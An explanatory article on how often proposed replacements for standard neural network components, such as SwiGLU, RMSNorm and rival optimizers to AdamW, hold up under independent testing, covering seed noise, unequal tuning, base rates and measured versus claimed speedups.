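# How often proposed replacements for standard deep learning components survive independent testing

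## What are the standard components, and when has a replacement survived?

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections based on data. Engineers build a network from interchangeable components: an activation function, a normalization layer, an attention mechanism, residual connections, a loss function, and the optimizer that carries out the training. Researchers have proposed many replacements for each of them. *Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024) catalogues 400 activation functions, and *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) lists more than a hundred optimizers.

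A new component is usually published with an experiment in which it beats the standard one. Others may not be able to reproduce the advantage, and it may not matter in a model a thousand times larger. Re-evaluations, in which people test published proposals they did not invent in one shared setup, have found that most changes to the leading network design bring no clear gain. To interpret such findings, readers need to know what the standard components do and what "survival" could mean.

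### One token through a transformer

That leading design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation and which underlies most large language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. In the text "The cat sat on the", the last token is "the", and the model first looks up its vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In the smallest of the LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 blocks of identical layout before the model makes its prediction. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) combined improvements from several earlier models into one design, so it is a convenient record of the usual choices around that year.

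Each block begins with normalization, which brings the vector back to a standard size so that values neither swell nor fade as blocks pile up. The 2017 transformer used LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and then rescales them. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which drops the subtraction:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of all xⱼ²)

where gᵢ is a learned scale. The hypothesis behind the change, in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), was that LayerNorm owed its success to the rescaling alone. When the entries already average zero, the two operations coincide. The position of the layer changed too. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each sub-layer, while LLaMA normalizes before it, for more stable training.

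Next comes attention, the only step in which "the" receives information from other tokens. Learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query of "the" with the key of each token up to and including itself, which gives one score per token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

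Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key, and dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel (32 in the smallest LLaMA). The formula doesn't depend on word order, so the model has to encode positions separately. The 2017 design added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the input vectors. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

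The block then adds the attention output to its input vector. This addition, called the residual connection, lets information, and later the training signal, pass through dozens of blocks along a direct path.

After a second normalization, the feed-forward layer processes each token on its own. In 2017 it was a matrix that widened the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, an activation function, and a matrix that narrowed it again. The activation was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Without some such bend, the two matrices would collapse into a single one and the layer could compute only linear functions. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half with a product of two paths, one of which acts as a gate on the other:

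ReLU version: max(0, xW₁) W₂

SwiGLU version: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, with Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

The sign ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SwiGLU uses three matrices where ReLU uses two, so Shazeer cut the inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in the test model. This kept the number of parameters the same, so extra size cannot explain a gain. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence".

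A second residual addition ends the block. After the last block, one more matrix and a softmax turn the vector for "the" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss function measures how bad this prediction was. Cross-entropy, the standard choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token was "mat" and the model gave it 25%, the loss is 1.39; at 50% it would be 0.69. Training averages this loss over millions of tokens and computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. AdamW, the usual optimizer in 2023, scales each parameter's step by that parameter's gradient history. It also shrinks the weights slightly in a separate operation, as *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proposed.

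| Component | Transformer of 2017 | Usual choice around 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | LayerNorm, after each sub-layer | RMSNorm, before each sub-layer |
| Attention | Softmax | Softmax |
| Position information | Sines and cosines added at the input | Rotary embeddings |
| Residual connection | Plain addition | Plain addition |
| Activation | ReLU | SwiGLU |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
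| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW |

These parts are trained using a recipe, a fixed set of training choices. LLaMA's recipe included batches of 4 million tokens and a learning rate that rose for 2,000 steps and then declined to a tenth of its peak. A recipe that suits one component can hurt another's performance, which is one reason comparisons go wrong.

### Five levels of survival

"It works" can mean at least five things about a replacement component.

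1. It replicates: the gain reappears when other people test it against an equally tuned baseline, the baseline being the standard configuration.
2. It transfers: the gain reappears in other code, on other data or on other tasks.
3. It holds at scale: the gain remains as model size and training data grow.
4. It is adopted: a large released model uses it.
5. It is retained: later generations of models still use it.

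The first three levels concern measured gains, so they assume that a gain is larger than chance would produce. Two runs of the same configuration score slightly differently if their random seeds differ, and the spread across such reruns is the noise floor. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters three times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Average accuracy on twelve benchmarks was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. These scores span 0.38 points, so a gain of a third of a point in a single run would not show that a new component was better.

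An invented example shows how a replacement can pass some levels of testing and fail others. Suppose a university group publishes an activation function called TiltGLU. In a 150-million-parameter model, TiltGLU reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens of text, while SwiGLU needs 14 billion, a speedup of 1.4. A second group repeats the experiment but tries as many learning rates for SwiGLU as the first group tried for TiltGLU. The speedup falls to 1.1, which is still outside the noise floor, so TiltGLU replicates with a quarter of its original gain. A third group uses its own code and trains on computer programs instead of web text. It also finds a speedup of 1.1, so TiltGLU transfers. Then someone compares the two functions in 7-billion-parameter models and finds a difference no larger than the noise, so TiltGLU does not hold at scale.

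Meanwhile, a company releases a large model that uses TiltGLU because its engineers noticed that the function keeps intermediate values small, which makes low-precision arithmetic safer. TiltGLU is now adopted, even though it failed at the third level. A year later the company returns to SwiGLU because faster code exists for it, so TiltGLU is not retained. Whether TiltGLU survived depends on the level, so a claim about survival has to state which level it refers to.

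SwiGLU has the best record of any activation function at the last two levels. Google's PaLM (2022) used it, and LLaMA followed. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) kept it, along with RMSNorm, rotary embeddings and AdamW. The main architectural changes in Llama 2 were a longer context and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as later models that use SwiGLU.

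SwiGLU's record at the first level is weaker than it looks. It did well when Narang, Chung and colleagues re-evaluated it in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), but Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, was a co-author, and both his original study and the re-evaluation built on Google's T5 model and code. Adoption doesn't provide the missing evidence either, because a company that trains one 70-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU does not find out how the same model would have done with ReLU.

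### Base rates and the choice of denominator

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. To estimate whether a new component will catch on, one can start from the share of earlier components that did. But every proposal belongs to many groups. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek writes that the probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and argues that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency.

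The survival rate can depend heavily on which proposals are counted. In a made-up example, 200 papers propose a replacement for one component. Thirty become well known, and eight include results from a model above one billion parameters. Developers of large models adopt four of the proposals, all of them well known and three of them with large-scale results. The survival rate is then 2% for all the proposals, 13% for the well-known ones, and 38% for those with large-scale results.

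| Reference class | Proposals | Adopted | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Well-known papers | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| Papers with large-scale evidence | 8 | 3 | 38% |

All three rates are correct. They differ by a factor of almost twenty because each step down the table discards mostly failures.

The published comparisons test a selected subset of what has been proposed. Kunc and Kléma collected 400 activation functions. They say that probably the most extensive earlier review, from 2022, listed just over 70 and benchmarked 18, which is under 5% of their 400. Schmidt and colleagues tested fifteen of their hundred-odd optimizers, chosen for popularity. The ones they left out accounted for less than 4% of optimizer mentions in preprint titles and abstracts in 2020, so the sample covers nearly all the discussion but only a small share of the optimizers proposed. Zhao and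 colleagues included only changes with at least one published evaluation at half a billion parameters or more, and they state that their set is neither a census nor a random sample. A failure rate from that study therefore applies only to proposals already evaluated at that scale. The rate for all published ideas is probably higher, though nobody has measured it.

Untested proposals count as failures in a measure of adoption, since no large model uses them, but as missing data in a measure of replication. If re-evaluators test 20 of the 200 proposals and 6 replicate, the rate among those tested is 30%, but the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, depending on the 180 that nobody tested. The 200 may also include duplicates, since Kunc and Kléma found several activation functions that authors had presented as new although they were already in the literature.

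"Well known" is the most misleading of the three classes, because proposals become well known partly by being adopted. SwiGLU appears on every list of notable activation functions in part because LLaMA used it, so counting it among the "well-known proposals" uses the outcome to decide what goes in the denominator. A forecaster needs a class whose members one could have listed before the outcome was known. By that rule, a preprint with a single small experiment belongs with the 200, and a method with a billion-parameter comparison belongs with the eight. The class of eight is a closer match for such a method, but it is so small that one more adoption among its members would move the rate from 38% to 50%.

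### A baseline that moves

The baseline also changes over time. Narang and colleagues called theirs the "Vanilla Transformer", but it already differed from the 2017 design by normalizing before each sub-layer and using a newer way to encode position. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues started from a Llama-style model with RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and grouped-query attention.

GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU from the same 2020 paper, shows how much the result of a test can depend on the baseline. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested it against a ReLU baseline, and it lowered the final training loss from 1.838 to 1.792, one of the better results in the study. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested it against a SwiGLU baseline, and it scored 48.34% to the baseline's 48.29%, a difference well within the noise.

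A component that survives becomes the baseline for later proposals. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests a new gate against SwiGLU at equal parameter count, much as Shazeer had tested SwiGLU against ReLU. Newer models also depart from the standard choices of 2023. Many of the open models from autumn 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* put a gate on the attention output, normalize queries and keys, or let each token attend to only a selection of earlier ones, and several replace the plain residual addition. However, one 33-billion-parameter model from October 2026 still has an ordinary Llama-style stack. A proposal published now may therefore have to beat a design that already includes earlier successful replacements, so success rates from tests against the 2017 transformer will tend to overstate its chances.

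## Why do claimed gains shrink when others test them?

The problem is older than the transformer. Before 2017, the leading neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, which stores its memory in a cell. In its later, widely used form, learned gates control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. Researchers published many variants and rivals, and between 2015 and 2017 three groups tested whether any were better than the LSTM.

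### Three re-evaluations of recurrent networks

In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each differing from it in one respect, on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and the prediction of Bach chorales. They ran a separate random search of 200 trials for every pairing of design and task, which took 5,400 training runs and almost 15 years of processor time, and compared the best tenth of each design's trials. No variant beat the standard LSTM by a statistically significant margin. The learning rate mattered far more than the choice of design, explaining over two thirds of the variation in test results on every task across the range they searched. However, six of the eight variants only removed a part of the standard LSTM, so the result is weaker evidence against new proposals than it sounds.

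*An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) describes a search for recurrent networks that outperform the LSTM. A program mutated known designs, evaluated 10,000 of them and tried 230,000 configurations in total. The GRU, a simpler rival from 2014, beat the LSTM on most tasks, but much of its lead came from the low starting value of the LSTM's forget gate. With the usual small random weights, the gate starts at about 0.5, so the network halves its memory at every step and keeps about 0.1% of it after ten. Adding 1 to the gate's input raises the starting value to 0.73, and about 4% survives ten steps. This change raised the LSTM's accuracy on an arithmetic task from 89.2% to 90.2%, above the GRU's 89.6%, and closed a little over half the gap on a task with XML text. The paper that introduced the forget gate in 2000 had already recommended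 this change, but many practitioners didn't know about it.

The search found a cell that beat both designs on the arithmetic and XML tasks. But on language modelling with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the same cell did worse than the LSTM with the corrected gate, with a perplexity of 94.6 against 79.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

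*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested the LSTM against two newer designs with better published results. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Every design had the same number of parameters, and an automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the dropout rates and a few other settings, which took thousands of training runs.

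| Design, about 24 million parameters | Published perplexity, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. It improved by more than ten points (the published figure is for a slightly larger model), while the RHN improved by about three. Melis and colleagues suspect that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it heavily, which is hard to avoid while developing a model. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but another group working in parallel reached 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size. On a third dataset, which tests character-by-character prediction, the LSTM and the RHN tied.

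### Unequal tuning

A baseline can end up under-tuned even when everyone acts in good faith. An inventor runs the new method dozens of times, adjusts it whenever the results are poor, and takes the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. The comparison then measures the effect of the extra tuning as well as the effect of the new component.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) measured how much better training alone can improve a model's accuracy. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, was still a common baseline, and a standard software library listed its accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark as 76.1%. They raised this to 80.4% with a modern training recipe and no change to the network. A new model from 2021 that was compared with the old figure therefore had an advantage of more than four points. In the library's figures, ResNeXt-50, a variant of about the same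 size, led ResNet-50 by 1.5 points. Under the paper's three new recipes, that lead shrank to 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 points.

Language model research has the same problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that retuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double training speed.

Copying the baseline's settings to the new method, or the reverse, can bias a comparison just as much. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needs about 0.1. In AdamW-style updates, the weights shrink at each step by the product of weight decay and learning rate, so an optimizer that works best with a smaller learning rate needs a larger weight decay for the same effect. Using one optimizer's best weight decay for both handicaps the other.

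Researchers leave some settings untuned because they don't think of them as settings. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, divides each parameter's step by a measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. Most people leave ε at 0.00000001. If ε is very large, it outweighs the gradient measure, every parameter gets the same divisor, and Adam becomes momentum, an older and simpler optimizer. A fully tuned Adam therefore cannot do worse than momentum, yet Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam did worse. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated one of those experiments and got the same ranking when they tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned ε and the momentum parameter, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. Across four of their test problems, the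 best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

### Seed noise and the best of many tries

Results vary by chance between training runs of the same model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model, estimated from five runs. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much spread as changing both. Benchmark accuracy can be noisier. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens gave widely different scores on many benchmarks, although a few measures were fairly stable.

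A comparison of two single runs contains the noise of both. For the twelve-benchmark average that Zhao and colleagues used, the baseline's standard deviation was 0.21 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.29. Two runs of the same configuration would differ by more than 0.58 points about one time in twenty. Averaging three runs on each side lowers that 0.58-point figure to about 0.33.

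Comparing the same pair of runs at many checkpoints does not show whether a gain will hold for other seeds. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), one version of a 123-million-parameter model consistently beat another across 30 checkpoints from a single seed. Tests with more seeds showed that this seed was about the best for the winning version and the worst for the losing one, and the paper concludes that the advantage was specific to that pair of runs.

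Testing many methods adds another source of false gains. Suppose 19 new components are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each gets one test at the 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

or 62%, a figure that Zhao and colleagues give for their own 19 tests. In a two-sided test, half of the false positives are apparent harms. The chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.975¹⁹, about 38%. The tests also share a baseline, so they are not really independent: one unlucky set of baseline runs makes every newcomer look good at once. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to about 0.26%, which brings the chance of any false positive back below 5%.

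Readers can make that correction only if they know how many tests there were. Suppose instead that an inventor tries ten worthless variants of an idea and publishes the best. Each variant has a 0.933 probability of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline's true score. The probability that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, almost exactly one half, so the best of ten is as likely as not to show a "gain" of 1.5 standard deviations or more. The expected gain is 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.32 points given the noise in the twelve-benchmark average above. For the best of a hundred, the expected gain is 2.5 standard deviations.

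Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds and got a mean accuracy of 79.72% with a standard deviation of 0.10. The calculation predicts a best run of about 79.97%, close to the actual best of 79.98%. The seed that scored highest on the usual test images did not score highest on a second set.

Picking the best result from a search exaggerates real gains too. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), AI agents searched for better configurations of a network that solves a physics equation. One chosen configuration had a lower error during the search than in any of ten later retrainings. Even so, the retrained networks' average error was more than a hundred times smaller than the baseline's. The simplest way to correct for this exaggeration is to retrain the chosen configuration with new random seeds, which removes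 the luck of selection from the measured gain.

The main reason people don't repeat training runs with different seeds is the compute required. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that estimating seed noise takes too much compute for large models and proposes measuring the fluctuation among a run's last few checkpoints instead. That shows how much a score varies within one run, but it could miss a seed that was lucky from the start. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which used three seeds for nearly all its pretraining runs up to 3.1 billion parameters, notes that such replication is still uncommon at this scale. It found that a constraint did not help, so it also reports the largest improvement consistent with the data, which for one version was between 0.0049 and 0.0003 in loss, depending on the training budget. A bound like this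 is much more informative than "no significant difference", which can also mean that the test was too noisy to detect one.

### Measuring too early, or measuring the wrong thing

Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The parameters keep overshooting good values while the rate is high, then settle as it falls, and the loss drops quickly. Methods differ in how much they gain from this last phase. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so a ranking at the halfway point may not hold at the end. Results also vary more between identical runs in mid-training. A third of the way through, identical ResNet-50 runs differed by as much as ten percentage points, compared with half a point at the end.

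Speedup claims are especially easy to get wrong when the learning rate schedules differ. Suppose AdamW trains for 100,000 steps, and a new optimizer with a shorter schedule reaches the same loss in 60,000. At step 60,000, the new optimizer has finished its learning rate decay and AdamW has not, so comparing them there makes the gap look far larger than it is. A fair comparison needs a separate AdamW run whose schedule also ends at step 60,000.

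Loss can be misleading even at the end of training, because it averages over all tokens, and many are easy to guess from the few words before them. A change that damages the model's ability to find one specific earlier word may barely move that average and still ruin performance on tasks that depend on such lookups. This may have happened with two attention variants that Zhao and colleagues tested. The variants' losses were within 3% of the baseline's, but their accuracy was 6 and 16 points lower. Only changes to attention showed this mismatch; a failed residual design also had a clearly worse loss.

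When the same team trained one baseline on two kinds of hardware, its average accuracy across twelve tasks differed by 0.01 points, but accuracy on single tasks moved by up to 2.9 points, some up and some down. Someone who chose the benchmark after seeing these results could have reported a gain even though the method hadn't changed.

### Faulty reimplementation

Errors in code can push a result either way. In an inventor's own experiment, a bug in the new method tends to get fixed because the poor results prompt someone to investigate, while nobody looks for a bug in the baseline that makes the new method look good. In a re-evaluation, the greater risk is a bug in the new method, since the testers know the baseline well but have to rebuild each new method from its description. A rebuilt method can also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they built only part of one residual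 design, hyper-connections, because their shared code gave no access to the inputs it needed, so its poor score is evidence about the reduced version.

Correct implementations of the same idea can also perform differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept the written descriptions of ideas fixed, collected independent programs for each, and compared the selected program with fresh implementations of the same idea on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs were ahead by 0.38 or 0.45 points, depending on how the system produced the code. This result is tentative because, in a stricter analysis, removing a single task nearly eliminated one of the two gaps. If it holds up, part of a published gain comes from one particular program, and others will not reproduce that part by following the paper.

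### Fixed recipe or separate tuning?

The two main ways to run a fair test are to train both networks with the same recipe or to tune a recipe for each, and they can give different results. Wightman and colleagues show this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, an image transformer of similar size. They put serious effort into a training recipe for each network, then trained each network with both recipes.

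| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network outperforms the other under its own training recipe, so a re-evaluation that trained both with either recipe would have favoured one network despite the identical conditions.

Zhao and colleagues defend the fixed recipe by arguing that tuning each method separately brings back the confound a controlled test is meant to remove, since a win may then reflect a luckier or longer search. A fixed recipe leaves testers no discretion over tuning, and it takes little enough compute to cover twenty methods at a billion parameters. They add that some changes did succeed under their recipe, and that when Narang and colleagues tried 25 settings for one failed design, 23 still fell short. But the successes show only that a new method can win under settings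 suited to the standard one, and the 25 settings were tried on a single design. Years of use have adapted the standard learning rate, warm-up and weight decay to the standard components. Winning under those settings is therefore a demanding test, and a new method that fails it may just have needed different ones.

The best argument for tuning each method separately is that "the same settings" often has no clear meaning. Choi and colleagues point out that settings with the same name can have different units in different optimizers, so using equal values or equal search ranges doesn't treat the optimizers equally. People who train models can adjust the settings, and they care about how each method performs when used properly. Greff and colleagues tuned every LSTM variant separately for this reason.

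The tuning budget can decide which optimizer wins. Suppose optimizer E gives the best results, but only in 2% of the settings one might try, while optimizer F gives slightly worse results in half of them. With four random trials, F has a 94% chance of hitting one of its good settings and E has an 8% chance. With a hundred trials, E's chance rises to 87%, and it will usually win. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) proposes scoring each optimizer by its expected result at a stated budget, and treats the range of settings to search as part of the optimizer. Schmidt and colleagues reported results at several budgets, the smallest of which was a single run. Both approaches still require judgement, because someone has to choose the ranges, and Choi and colleagues admit they could not quantify the effort that went into choosing theirs.

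Testing with a fixed recipe shows whether a component improves an existing system when nothing else changes, while tuning each method separately shows which is better after a given amount of work on each. Separate tuning is the more relevant test of whether a new component is better in general, at least for optimizers, whose settings matter so much. It also takes more compute. Almost no one can run a thorough search at the size of a leading model, so testers search on small models and predict the settings for larger ones. Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion, so the fairness of their comparison at that size depends on how good the extrapolation is.

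## How many optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW?

Several groups have compared AdamW with its rivals, tuning each optimizer separately. Most of the rivals change one part of AdamW, so this section explains AdamW's update rule first.

### AdamW and its rivals

For each parameter w, AdamW keeps two running averages, m for the gradient g and v for the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

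It then changes the parameter:

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is the same small constant as in Adam. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The gradient's size cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 10 both move by about η per step. If a gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1, m stays close to zero while v stays at 1, and with β₁ at 0.9 the parameter moves by only about 5% of η per step. AdamW therefore takes larger steps when a parameter's gradients are consistent over time than when they keep changing sign.

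Each gradient is a noisy estimate because it comes from a single batch of data. Variance-reduced optimizers try to lessen the effect of that noise. NAdamW gives the newest gradient extra weight in the step. MARS adds to each gradient a multiple of its change from the previous one, then updates the averages. Cautious AdamW cancels the step for every parameter where the step's direction conflicts with the current gradient, and enlarges the remaining steps to compensate. AdEMAMix, a related method, adds a second, much slower average that can include gradients from thousands of steps earlier.

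AdamW stores two extra numbers, m and v, for every parameter, and memory-saving optimizers store less. Lion, discovered by an automated evolutionary search, keeps only m and uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount. Adam-mini keeps m but shares one value of v across each block of parameters.

Matrix-based optimizers use the matrix structure of most parameters, whereas AdamW treats each entry separately. Soap tracks how the rows and columns of a matrix's gradient vary together, rotates the gradient into coordinates that follow those patterns, takes an Adam-style step there and rotates the result back. Muon roughly equalizes the strength of a matrix's update in all directions. Kron and Scion are also matrix-based.

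Sophia divides m by an estimate of the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as a parameter moves. This makes its steps longer where the curvature is low and shorter where it is high. Sophia updates the estimate every few steps and caps the size of each step to limit the damage from a bad estimate.

### Tests before the language-model benchmarks

Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that tuning ε and momentum could erase the differences between optimizers. Schmidt and colleagues then tested fifteen optimizers and found that the best choice depended on the problem. Wen and colleagues interpret those results to mean that unequal tuning could explain most of the speedup that the optimizers' inventors claimed.

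In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues compared AdamW, Lion and Sophia on two language models with 120 million and 220 million parameters. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the outcome as roughly a tie, except on a few tasks where AdamW did much better. Both models were older types trained to fill gaps in text, so the result may not apply to models that predict the next token.

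AlgoPerf is a public competition in which the organizers tune the optimizers. Entrants submit an optimizer and a range of settings that must serve for every task. The organizers draw five settings from that range, run them on fixed hardware and record how long the best one takes to reach a target. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, reported the first results, from eight tasks that included translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. The winner was Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based forerunner of Soap, which trained about 28% faster than a NAdamW baseline. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks but won because it did well on most of them. Four other entries also beat the baseline. In a separate contest without any tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. It replaces the usual decline of the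 learning rate with an average over past parameter values.

The competition showed that some methods can beat a strong relative of AdamW in wall-clock training time. However, none of its tasks involved training a language model to predict the next token, the setting in which inventors were claiming twofold speedups.

### Eleven optimizers under equal tuning

Wen and colleagues tested those claims on Llama-style models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They compared AdamW with ten rivals: NAdamW, MARS, Cautious AdamW, Lion, Adam-mini, Muon, Scion, Kron, Soap and Sophia. They also varied the Chinchilla ratio, which is the amount of training data divided by the compute-optimal amount (about 20 tokens per parameter), from 1 to 8. At a ratio of 8, the largest model trained on 193 billion tokens.

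In the first of three tuning phases, they changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and data. For AdamW at 300 million parameters, doubling the warm-up to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and then halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

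This search takes too much compute to repeat everywhere, so in the second phase they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with model size or data. These were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Kron. This phase added six more combinations. In the third phase, they fitted curves to the best settings found so far and used them to predict settings for 1.2 billion parameters. To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size and found that the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They did not report a similar check for the other optimizers.

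To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L at each model size as a function of the number of training tokens D:

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + c

The constant c is the loss that AdamW would approach with unlimited data. Suppose a rival reaches loss L after D_rival tokens. Solving the formula for D gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match it:

D_AdamW = (α / (L − c))^(1/B)

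Speedup = D_AdamW / D_rival

At 300 million parameters, AdamW's losses after 6, 12, 24 and 48 billion tokens were 3.264, 3.166, 3.094 and 3.043. The best-fitting curve is loss = 0.822 × D^(−0.466) + 2.9075, where D is billions of tokens. Soap reached a loss of 3.030 after 48 billion tokens. By the curve, AdamW would need (0.822 / 0.1225)^(1/0.466), or about 59.4 billion, to match it, so Soap's speedup is 59.4 / 48 ≈ 1.24. The speedup is this large, even though the losses differ by only 0.013, because extra data helps so little at this stage. By the same curve, changing two routine AdamW settings, warm-up and batch size, in the first phase gave a speedup of about 1.2, roughly the same as switching to Soap.

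No optimizer achieved a speedup over AdamW of more than 1.4 times. In models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers achieved about 1.3 times, and those that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times. Lion and Adam-mini were at most 5% slower than AdamW, a reasonable tradeoff if memory is scarce. The speedups of the matrix-based optimizers grew with more data but shrank in larger models, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size and a Chinchilla ratio of 8, AdamW's loss was 2.752, and NAdamW and Soap both reached 2.749. Despite its lower loss, NAdamW averaged 66.7% on benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW.

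These speedups are measured in tokens rather than training time, and matrix operations make each step slower. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which careful programming kept the extra time under 10%. A speedup of 1.1 in tokens could still save no training time.

### Claimed and measured speedups

Wen and colleagues list ten published claims of speedups over AdamW. Eight are for a 2x speedup, one is for 3x, and Soap's is for 1.4x. The comparison below sets four of these claims against the measured speedups. The measured ranges for MARS and Cautious AdamW come from applying the formula above to the losses of the 520-million-parameter models.

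| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| MARS | 2 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | 1.04 to 1.07 |

Most of the difference between claimed and measured gains comes from the baseline. A widely copied AdamW recipe comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Retuning it can make training twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters, which is as large as most of the gains claimed for new optimizers. The MARS and Cautious AdamW experiments used a baseline of this kind, although the first version of the MARS paper reported that AdamW improved significantly at a learning rate of 0.003. Soap's inventors ran a separate search for AdamW's settings, and their claim came closest to the measured value. *Navigating LLM Valley*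 (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine kinds of settings that must be tuned for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision.

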